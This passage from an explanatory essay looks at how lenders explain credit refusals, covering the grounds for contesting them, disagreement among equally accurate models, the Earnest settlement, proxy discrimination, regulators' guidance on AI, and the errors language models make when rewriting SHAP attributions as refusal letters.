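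For refusals like the family's, Arunkumar tested only language models as readers. Six models read 120 refusals, each with at least two unconnected reasons, and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one reason, their choices addressed all the reasons in 1 to 4 percent of trials. When it gave every reason, they did so in 11 to 96 percent, depending on the model. A real family might do better than the models after a single-reason letter, because it could ask the housing office whether anything else stood in the way, though nothing in the letter suggests that it should ask.

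## Using an explanation to show that a decision was wrong

Some refused borrowers believe they would have repaid the loan, so they don't want advice on how to qualify next time. To contest the refusal, they need evidence that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender by the lender's own standards, and conclude that the usual explanations don't provide it.

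### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can observe this when the bank decides, so the bank approves applicants whose chance of repayment is above a threshold. A refusal is *epistemically* incorrect if the applicant's true features put them above that threshold.

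Let $y$ be 1 if the borrower would repay and 0 if not, let $p(x)$ be the true chance of repayment for someone with features $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The bank has only its model's estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded features $\tilde x$, which may contain errors. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the two correct decisions and the actual one are

$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\mathbf 1[p(x)>\tau],\qquad \hat d=\mathbf 1[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

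Suppose the bank requires an 80 percent chance of repayment and refuses every applicant whose features indicate a 70 percent chance. All these refusals are epistemically correct, although seven in ten of the applicants would have repaid.

Both definitions take the bank's threshold for granted. A borrower may also object that the threshold is too strict or that the model is discriminatory, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical challenges aside. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation, where a bank will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own principles.

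### The larger loan that the model would have approved

One experiment tested what an ordinary explanation can prove, using a decision tree trained on the German Credit data and grown without limit. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. LIME gave the loan amount a weight of +0.0614, which means that for similar applications, a larger loan improved the chance of approval. The tree would indeed have approved this applicant for 1,382.

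Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model has made a mistake. Either it was wrong to refuse a loan of 1,344, or it would have been wrong to approve one of 1,382. In the second case, the applicant has found an error that would have worked in their favor.

This model was right for about 68 percent of the applicants held back for testing, whereas approving everyone would have been right for about 70 percent.

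The LIME weight alone proves even less than the comparison of the two loans. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an invented model that has one feature. Here is a mirror image of their example, in which the bank approves anyone with a better than 50 percent chance of repaying:

| Loan | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
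| €5,500 | 45% | 10% | Refuse | Refuse |
| €6,000 | 40% | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| €6,500 | 35% | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |

LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate rises with the size of the loan. The estimate should fall as the loan grows, and every estimate is too low, but all three refusals are still correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's explanation conflicts with common sense, the model is inaccurate somewhere near the borrower's record, provided that LIME's straight line fits the model closely enough and the common-sense rule is true. The rule may be false. For instance, very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income may sometimes mean a higher risk. Most models are also inaccurate somewhere, so an inaccuracy nearby is weak evidence that the borrower's own estimate is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues expect Shapley values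 to do no better, even with a counterfactual as the reference, because the calculation relies on the model's output for records far from the borrower's.

The applicant who asked for 1,344 can still use the comparison of the two loans to negotiate. If the bank defends the refusal, it has to admit that its model would wrongly approve a loan only 38 larger, which is a good reason for an employee to look at the application. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. The comparison could be enough to trigger a review, but it isn't enough to overturn the refusal.

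### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think that three other kinds of evidence do justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Lenders usually have many such models to choose from. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that every model with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on the test data. Such models can still make different predictions about the same person, which is called *predictive multiplicity*.

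Suppose a lender repeats its training process 100 times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 30 of the resulting models approve the borrower while 70 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random had at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this borrower. This conclusion depends on the borrower's record being accurate and the lender having no reason to prefer the model it used.

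This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30 percent is the risk the lender ran before it picked a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender happened to pick one of the 70 models that got it right. The disagreement does show that the lender's method is unreliable for this borrower, which justifies having a person decide but not approving the loan automatically.

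In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend this. They call the smaller share, 30 percent here, the *conflict ratio*, and advise companies not to rely on the system alone when the ratio is high. Estimating the ratio doesn't take many models. With 500 decision trees trained on the COMPAS data, they found at least one dissenting tree for 48 percent of the defendants. An exhaustive search that found more than two million trees raised this only to 52 percent.

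Those percentages may overstate how common disagreement is, because one tree in two million that disagrees is enough to count. The search also included trees that scored up to five points below the best on a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity, and a lender could fairly reply that such trees aren't equally good. A lender can also underestimate disagreement. Models trained on exactly the same data tended to agree too much, so the lender has to vary the data as well as the settings. A conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the lender missed the models that disagree.

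How much good models disagree depends on the task. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data on about 17,500 releases to study a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners far more often than in the theoretical worst case. For cases where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. A lender that copied this policy would approve everyone whom at least one good model approves, so its approvals would depend partly on how many models it had trained.

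There is less evidence for lending. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports that on nine public credit datasets, between 45 and 100 percent of the candidate models performed nearly as well as the best one, but this doesn't show how many borrowers they would treat differently. A lender could also try to remove disagreement between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes using data held back from training to correct models where they conflict, even if this loses some accuracy.

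### A wrong entry in the file

The simplest ground for reversing a refusal is a mistake in the borrower's data. If the borrower can prove the true values, and the model approves the corrected record, the lender should reverse the refusal. This assumes that the model is right, which a lender that uses it can hardly deny. In the income and debt example, if the high debt belongs to somebody else, correcting that entry alone is enough for approval.

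Borrowers can't easily find such mistakes, because they usually know only the information they supplied. The lender may also hold duplicate entries in a credit history, or another person's court records. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show borrowers the data used in the decision and let them run the model on corrected values.

A counterfactual explanation may reveal a data error, but only if it happens to mention the incorrect figure. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the explanation includes the ratio she needed, she can work out that hers is already lower. If it mentions only something else, such as a larger deposit, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could ask her to confirm her record, which would catch the mistake regardless of the explanation.

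### Facts that the model never considered

The information a model uses can also be correct but leave out a fact that would change the decision. For the man with more than €300,000 and a mediocre SCHUFA score, that fact was his savings, which the score ignores. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who shows the professor earlier drafts of the essay.

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, the prediction would have been different if Yaojun weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so linking them to fatigue is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The explanation is useful here because it identifies the link that doesn't hold for Yaojun, although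 Yaojun needs some medical knowledge to see why.

To support this ground, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the decision maker uses the old and new information as well as possible. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the borrower has to argue that it matters.

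The proof also treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad. A cautious lender that demands an 80 percent chance of repayment could make more wrong decisions in total after learning more, though its mistakes would cost it less overall. The result also assumes that the lender learns facts whether they help or hurt the borrower's case, but a refused borrower has every reason to mention only those that help. A lender should take such facts seriously, but it may reasonably ask for others.

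US borrowers already have a limited right of this kind. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender that uses credit histories must, on request, consider information suggesting that the borrower's history misrepresents their creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to change its decision.

### What EU law may already provide

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as giving people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for wrong data, since the EU's highest court has confirmed that people may check the data a company holds about them. People could also use their right to express their view of an automated decision to raise overlooked facts.

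Freiesleben and colleagues also read the right to an explanation as covering the chance to try other inputs and information about disagreement among models. This reading has weaker support. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but it let the company provide that information rather than requiring it to let people try inputs themselves. A lender that has trained only one model has no information about disagreement to give, and a right to information doesn't obviously oblige it to train more. Their argument here relies on a recital about minimizing errors, and recitals are not binding.

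Frohnapfel and colleagues rely instead on the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". They focus on "specific persons", but a provider could argue that "or groups of persons" makes figures for each group enough. The provider would also give this information to authorities and the companies using the system, not to the refused borrower.

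### Letting people test the model themselves

A company that chooses which counterfactual to reveal can avoid the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. To build a discrimination case, Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have led to an interview. An explanation that a PhD would have helped might have been equally true but useless for his case.

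The company can't easily cover every possibility either. A model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have invited if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With five yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose their own changes and query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system.

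*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar proposal in more detail. A refused person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made the decision, and could then submit up to 50 altered records. In one example, Maria, who is 58, is scored 0.42 by a hiring system that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

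Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. The coding may also contribute to it, because a borderline case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims. A strong case could therefore be counted as having access because it was strong. The figures don't show that access to queries would help the people who currently lose.

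### Gaming, trade secrets and the burden on the borrower

Lenders may fear that borrowers would use the queries to find out what to put on the next application. The risk depends on whether the lender verifies what people write. A borrower who learns that a certain loan purpose gets approved could lie about it, but one who learns that late payments matter can't erase them from a credit bureau's files. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge, so gaming could increase inequality.

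The same queries could help a competitor copy the model. Stewart replies that people would see only scores and that 50 queries are too few to map the model. That seems right for one person, since Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to learn how a model responds to small changes in ten features. But 400 refused applicants working with the same advice company could reach that number with 50 queries each, so a limit per person isn't enough on its own. Companies could also cheat by making the model behave better on test queries. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes unannounced audits.

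The burden on the borrower is harder to deal with. People who are refused have to find the errors in their own cases, whereas experts have to show that a model works in general. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder but may not have realized that it was relevant to the test. Case workers would help, but Huang and Grote don't say how much they could acceptably cost.

Lenders could do some of the checking themselves, so that borrowers wouldn't have to suspect a problem first. They could ask applicants to confirm their data before deciding, and pass cases with a high conflict ratio to an employee. They could also automatically run Stewart's standard set of 10 to 15 queries on protected characteristics. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether companies that can't support challenges should automate such decisions at all.

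### Where attributions help

Attributions help a borrower with 50 queries and a file of several hundred entries decide what to check first, because they show which entries raised the estimated risk most. If late payments rank highest and the borrower has never paid late, the file probably contains an error, and the next step is to correct the entry and run the model again.

Attributions can also help borrowers decide which overlooked facts to mention. A borrower who learns that recent credit inquiries counted heavily can explain that they all came from comparing offers for the same mortgage. Without the attribution, the borrower might have written to the bank about their salary instead.

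To help show that a decision was wrong, the lender should compute the attributions against more than one reference person, because a wrong entry gets no attribution if the reference person has the same entry. Missing entries are harder still to spot. If a borrower's oldest account never reached the credit bureau, the list of attributions can show only a short credit history, and the borrower has to work out which account is missing.

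## A bank supervisor reading a lender's explanations

A refused borrower has one letter and perhaps a copy of one file, but a public authority can demand the model, the records of every applicant and the lender's internal messages. It also asks different questions: whether the lender's letters are true in general, and whether the lender's rules unfairly disadvantage some groups. One applicant's attributions aren't enough to answer either question.

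### The case against Earnest

Earnest is a US company that makes and refinances student loans. Its models recommend whom to approve and at what interest rate. Massachusetts investigated these models and announced the outcome in a July press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The terms are in the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement made in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denies the allegations and signed without admitting to them.

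Until September 2017, the refinancing model based part of each applicant's score on their college's *cohort default rate*, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's students default on their loans. The attorney general's main allegation about the model is that using this rate affected approvals and loan terms, and was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.

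The model was a scorecard with hand-chosen variables and weights, so Earnest's staff could have seen how each applicant's college affected their score without an attribution method. Such a method wouldn't have revealed the problem, because one applicant's points don't show how the same rule affects everyone else. The attorney general alleges that Earnest never tested for those wider effects.

According to the attorney general, Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model at their discretion, for example by giving better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Attributions may be entirely faithful to a model that imitates such decisions, but they can't show whether those decisions were sound.

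Until June 2023, Earnest automatically turned down people who did not have at least a green card, before they could submit a full application. An examiner who studied only the attributions for risk scores would have missed this rule, because the people it excluded never received a score.

The attorney general also alleges that Earnest's refusal letters gave wrong or vague reasons. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational factors the models used, including the cohort default rate, the school's rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another.

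Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without knowing how it had reached that decision. Good attributions would have helped that employee, but not a colleague whose menu of reasons lacked the right phrase.

### What Earnest must do now

Earnest must stop using the cohort default rate and school rank, and drop the green card rule. It must test its models and automatic refusal rules for discrimination every year. It must also define events that require an extra test, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

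For each application, Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the decision. If it made the loan, it must also store the price and the repayment history. The attorney general can ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts customers. With these records, the state's experts could compare the model's predictions with actual defaults.

The settlement is less precise about the letters. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and it must be able to validate each reason in every letter. But the settlement doesn't define "interpretable", and the scorecard behind the main allegation would meet most definitions. It also doesn't specify how to validate a reason, and the well-known tests of faithfulness can support different reasons for the same refusal.

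### A trait that never appears among the reasons

Most lenders' models have no input for race, so race can't receive an attribution. It can still affect who gets a loan, because other features can act as proxies for it.

Suppose a lender's model adds 20 risk points for late payments and 15 for having attended a college with a high default rate. The lender refuses anyone with more than 30 points, so it refuses only people with both. Late payments are equally common in two groups of applicants, A and B, but more people in group B went to high-default colleges:

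| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Late payments | 200 | 200 |
| High-default college | 200 | 600 |
| Both, so refused | 40 | 120 |

The lender refuses three times as many people in group B. Compared with an approved applicant who has neither problem, all 160 refused applicants have the same attributions, with 20 points for late payments and 15 for the college. Their letters would be accurate and identical, so nobody could tell from them that the college rule affects one group much more than the other.

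This example has one proxy, and it appears in every letter. In a model with hundreds of features, the effect may be split among so many proxies that no letter mentions it. If ten features linked to race add 2 points each and late payments add 15, late payments are listed first, although the ten features together add 20. Grouping the features would help only if someone already suspected that they belonged together.

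Proxies are often useful for judging credit, which makes them hard to ban. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. But a record of paying rent on time may be the best evidence for someone who has never had a loan or a credit card. If a letter gives "rental history" as a reason, the supervisor still has to find out whether the lender is measuring reliability or, in effect, applicants' neighborhoods.

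PYMNTS adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental record. If the record came from a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report, but the attribution would be the same whatever the source.

Some versions of SHAP can credit a feature the model doesn't use, which makes them unsuitable for refusal letters but possibly useful to a supervisor. If someone added group membership to the records in the example, a version that averages over similar people would give 1.5 points to membership of group B, although group membership isn't an input to the model. The supervisor could get the same warning more simply by comparing the groups' average scores, which are 7 for group A and 13 for group B.

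### Testing outcomes directly

Lawyers call it *disparate impact* when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. The usual test compares approval rates, prices, or the model's error rates across groups. In the example, counting the refusals is enough to find the pattern, which the letters don't show.

Outcome tests involve choices too, such as whether to compare refusal rates or approval rates. The lender refuses group B three times as often as group A, but it approves 88 percent of group B and 96 percent of group A, a ratio of 0.92. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a warning sign. Testers also have to know who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so testers often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

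The comparison group matters here, just as the reference does for attributions. *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* reports that banks often objected when examiners compared them with "peer" banks that were much larger or had been in the area longer.

A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the lender did anything wrong. People from high-default colleges may be more likely to default than other people whose records are otherwise the same. The lender in the example can't check this for late payers, because it refuses all late payers who went to such colleges. A supervisor could look instead at people without late payments, since the lender approves them wherever they studied. If their colleges don't help predict who defaults, the 15 points are hard to defend.

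Federal authorities now have less reason to run such tests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stopped examining them for disparate impact. The April 2026 change to Regulation B also removed the effects test, which had covered disparate impact. Choosing a feature because it stands in for race would still be illegal, but proving a violation requires evidence of why the lender chose the feature.

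Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to this retreat in its answers to questions from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It argued that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking proxies, so disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect the discrimination. It wants Congress to write such analysis into law.

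The college example supports the first part of this argument, since nothing in the 160 letters shows the gap. States can also act without Congress. Massachusetts claimed that Earnest's use of the cohort default rate violated the federal Act, but it also claimed separately that the practice was unfair under its own consumer protection law.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

A supervisor that relies on a lender's attributions also has to consider who produced them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations computed after the fact don't work when the provider and recipient have opposed interests.

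Bordt and colleagues start from the difference between debugging a model and defending a decision. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A lender that has to explain a refusal to a customer or regulator would often prefer the explanation least likely to cause trouble. The lender picks the method and its settings, including the reference, and different choices can give different reasons for the same decision. The recipient can't show that the lender picked the wrong explanation, because there is no ground truth to check it against. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations can't provide the transparency lawmakers want from them.

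The problem isn't limited to choosing among honest methods, because a lender can also make attributions misreport what its model relies on.

This is a strong objection to relying on a letter alone, but a weaker one when a supervisor can inspect the model. Once the model, method and reference are fixed, each feature has only one exact Shapley value, which the supervisor can recompute. There is no correct choice of method and reference, but the supervisor can make that choice instead of the lender, preferably before either has seen the results.

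However, a supervisor with this much access can also run the model on any records it likes and compare outcomes between groups, so it has little need for the lender's explanations. The argument is therefore a good reason to give supervisors access to models instead of asking lenders for more elaborate explanations.

The conflict of interest also depends on the question being asked. A bank loses money when its model underestimates the risk of default, so the bank and its supervisor both want to find that fault. But if a proxy makes the model more profitable, the bank has much less reason to look for it.

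### Using attributions to find faults

Defenders of attributions can reply that supervisors, like developers, can use them to decide what to investigate next without treating them as proof.

A supervisor can use attributions to trace a gap that an outcome test has already found. In the college example, group B's average score is 6 points higher than group A's. Late payments contribute an average of 4 points in both groups, while the college contributes 3 points in group A and 9 in group B, so the college rule accounts for the whole gap. When a model has hundreds of features, a supervisor can use this kind of calculation to find a few that deserve a closer look.

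The supervisor would still have to retrain the model without the suspect feature to learn what removing it would do. The new model might rely more heavily on other proxies, and the gap might hardly shrink. The supervisor would also need to know how much less accurate the new model would be.

Attributions are even more useful for checking letters in bulk. An examiner at Earnest could have computed the leading factors for every refused applicant and compared them with the reasons in the letters. If educational factors often ranked near the top but rarely appeared in the letters, the examiner would have had good reason to look at the menu. An outcome test would miss this fault, because a lender can approve every group at the same rate and still give false reasons to applicants in all of them.

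This check would work even if experts disagreed about the best reference. The choice of reference may change which of two factors ranks first, but it is unlikely to explain why a whole category of factors is missing from thousands of letters. The examiner could repeat the calculation with several references to confirm this.

### What regulators ask of banks

Regulators could require banks to explain their models better, or accept that some models are hard to explain and control them in other ways. The Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues examines this choice. They find that regulators' rules on managing models rarely mention explainability but often imply it, because a bank can hardly document, validate and oversee a model that its own staff don't understand.

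Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't think banks can meet such requirements simply by adding SHAP or LIME, which can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that regulators might allow a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could restrict where banks use them or limit how far the results can reduce that amount.

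This is sensible when the main danger is that the bank loses money, since monitoring can reveal that a model's predictions are getting worse. It is less satisfactory for refused applicants, because good average performance doesn't explain why the bank refused any one of them.

US bank regulators now have separate guidance for different types of model. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk. The new version covers conventional models, including most credit scores, but not generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence.

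The framework covers credit decisions among many other uses. The OCC advises examiners to focus on what could happen if a system fails rather than on how sophisticated it is. By that standard, a simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A program that automatically refuses loans would presumably also need strict controls, even if its rules were simple.

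According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework lists explainability among the factors banks could consider when they classify a system's risk. The OCC also warns that complex and opaque systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that a bank is breaking the law. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do.

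Better Markets published its criticism later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also said the OCC had neglected the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks.

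Examiners need to know how to check whether a bank is meeting its legal duty to give reasons, and a warning that outcomes may be hard to explain doesn't help them do that. The OCC can fairly reply that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged, including this one, and that conventional credit models come under the April guidance, but examiners already know that the duty exists.

Better Markets also said, with some justification, that the OCC was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Yet the section on governance suggests that a bank's board may set such a limit.

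Like the OCC, state agencies examine banks' AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request.

In a broader report that November, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every unfavorable credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The audits would change more, because lenders already owe most refused applicants an explanation. The guarantee would mostly produce more letters like the 160 in the college example, while an auditor with the applicants' records could compare outcomes between groups and check thousands of letters against the model.

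## A language model that turns attributions into prose

Earnest's employees picked the reasons for refusal letters from a menu. Some lenders and researchers now want a language model to write the reasons instead. A credit model scores the applicant, SHAP or LIME computes the attributions, and the language model turns the largest ones into a few sentences. The language model plays no part in the decision, unlike language models that decide cases.

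The main benefit is readability. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis et al., 2026) applied a standard readability formula to the raw output of five explanation methods and found that it required postgraduate reading ability. Of the three small language models that rewrote this output, the one with the most readable prose lowered the requirement to about 13 years of schooling.

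A sentence such as "your income raised your risk" can be wrong because it does not match the attributions or because the attributions do not match the credit model, and these two faults need different checks.

### A letter that reversed three factors

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built the whole pipeline using public records of 32,581 loan applications. Their credit model merges the estimates of four tree-based models and a neural network. Out of 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, it ranked about 5 the wrong way round, compared with 13 for a logistic regression on the same data. A random forest, which just averages many decision trees, missed only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than the merged model did.

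The letters came from phi-2, a Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its prompt contained the estimated risk, the applicant's details and the four largest attributions, each marked as increasing or decreasing the risk. It also listed the features that mattered most across all applicants, but not whether they increased or decreased the risk.

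Pratama and Tseng audited the case of a 34-year-old renter who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The credit model estimated a 94 percent chance of default.

| Factor | Attribution | What phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
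| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text gives the wrong direction for three of its four factors, and age wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt. The text also omits the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution. An applicant who read it would not learn that asking for a full year's income was the main problem.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that phi-2 followed general associations about credit rather than the numbers. That could explain the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the income, because most people expect a good income to lower the risk, and the attribution showed the same effect. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the applicant as high-risk, and phi-2 presented almost everything it mentioned as a cause.

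This is one letter from one weak model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But the prompt included the correct directions, so careful instructions aren't enough to prevent them.

### Why income can count both ways

Pratama and Tseng also examined the attributions for 100 applicants. The attribution to income had its more common sign in only 53 percent of cases, which they call close to a coin flip and consider part of the reason the letter went wrong.

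But a perfectly consistent model could produce a figure near 50 percent. Suppose a model subtracts one risk point for every $1,000 of income, and the reference is an average income of $60,000. Someone who earns $70,000 gets −10 points for income, and someone who earns $50,000 gets +10. If half of the applicants earn more than the average and half earn less, each sign appears half the time, and every sign is correct. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens note in *How good is my story?* (2024) that the sign of a SHAP value depends strongly on whether the feature is above or below its average.

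Interactions can also change the sign. As Pratama and Tseng acknowledge, the same income may be reassuring for a small loan but worrying for a large one. To find out whether the signs were unreliable, they would have had to repeat the calculation for the *same* applicant and see whether the sign changed. The 53 percent comes from comparing different applicants, so it doesn't measure reliability.

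The comparison of SHAP with LIME is more worrying. Their lists of the ten most important features overall had eight in common, an overlap of 0.80, but two random lists of ten would share about six because there were only 17 features. The two rankings of the eight shared features were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), and with so few features even this could be due to chance. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

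SHAP gives each feature a share of the gap between the model's output and a reference, while LIME describes how the model behaves near the applicant, so some disagreement is normal. Pratama and Tseng rescaled the two sets of numbers and averaged them before choosing the top four, and the average measures neither of these things. It would have been hard to say what the letter meant even if phi-2 had restated the average perfectly.

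### Stronger models and plausible mistakes

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five larger language models on 400 unfavorable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each prompt gave the three features with the largest SHAP values, whatever their sign. The researchers measured how often the text gave the right value for a feature, the right direction and the right place in the ranking:

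| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks | Directions, credit data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The best model is far more reliable than phi-2 was in the audited case. But each letter covers three features, so with an error rate of 1.4 percent per direction, about 4 letters in 100 could still contain a wrong direction. For GPT-4.1, as many as 17 in 100 could.

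In 86 percent of the errors about a feature's direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German Credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini always described it as one. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". They are hard for applicants to spot because they match what applicants expect.

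Some of these mistakes begin with the choice of features for the prompt. For a third of the students in the study, all three features in the prompt had *lowered* the estimated risk of failing, so the prompt contained no good reason for the unfavorable decision. Two of the models then produced a false one, citing past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class. FinRegLab found the same fault in tools that ignored the sign of an attribution. A lender that gave the language model only the features that had raised the risk would remove the most common source of this error, although the model could still pick up other features from the applicant's details, as phi-2 did with age.

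The errors also affected some groups more than others. In a set of Saudi employment records, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in this range, so the text gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Changing the stated age of young employees made almost no difference to the model's accuracy, so the errors depended on their other details rather than the age label.

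The two most accurate models showed no significant gaps of this kind, but their letters were still unequal in other ways. When the prompt included race and gender, 38 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white law school applicants included a statement that these had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 percent of its letters to white applicants. The letters were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimer left less room for the explanation. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15 percent of the less important features when the prompt included race, and 28 percent when it didn't.

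Leaving such characteristics out of the prompt mostly solved this second problem but not the first. With the characteristics left out, only the two most accurate models showed no significant gap between groups on any measure. Lenders may find those models awkward to use, because they would have to send applicants' financial details to an outside company. The smaller models that a lender could run on its own computers made more mistakes.

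### Copying a ranking or guessing it

A lender could skip the attributions and ask the language model why the credit model refused someone. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on consumer loans with 24 features, using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain a logistic regression and a tree-based model.

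When the prompt contained the ranked features, the language models copied the ranking almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 outputs was a feature name that referred to the past two months instead of the past two years. But this task was much easier than writing a letter, because the models only had to return the names in the same order, without directions, explanations or sentences.

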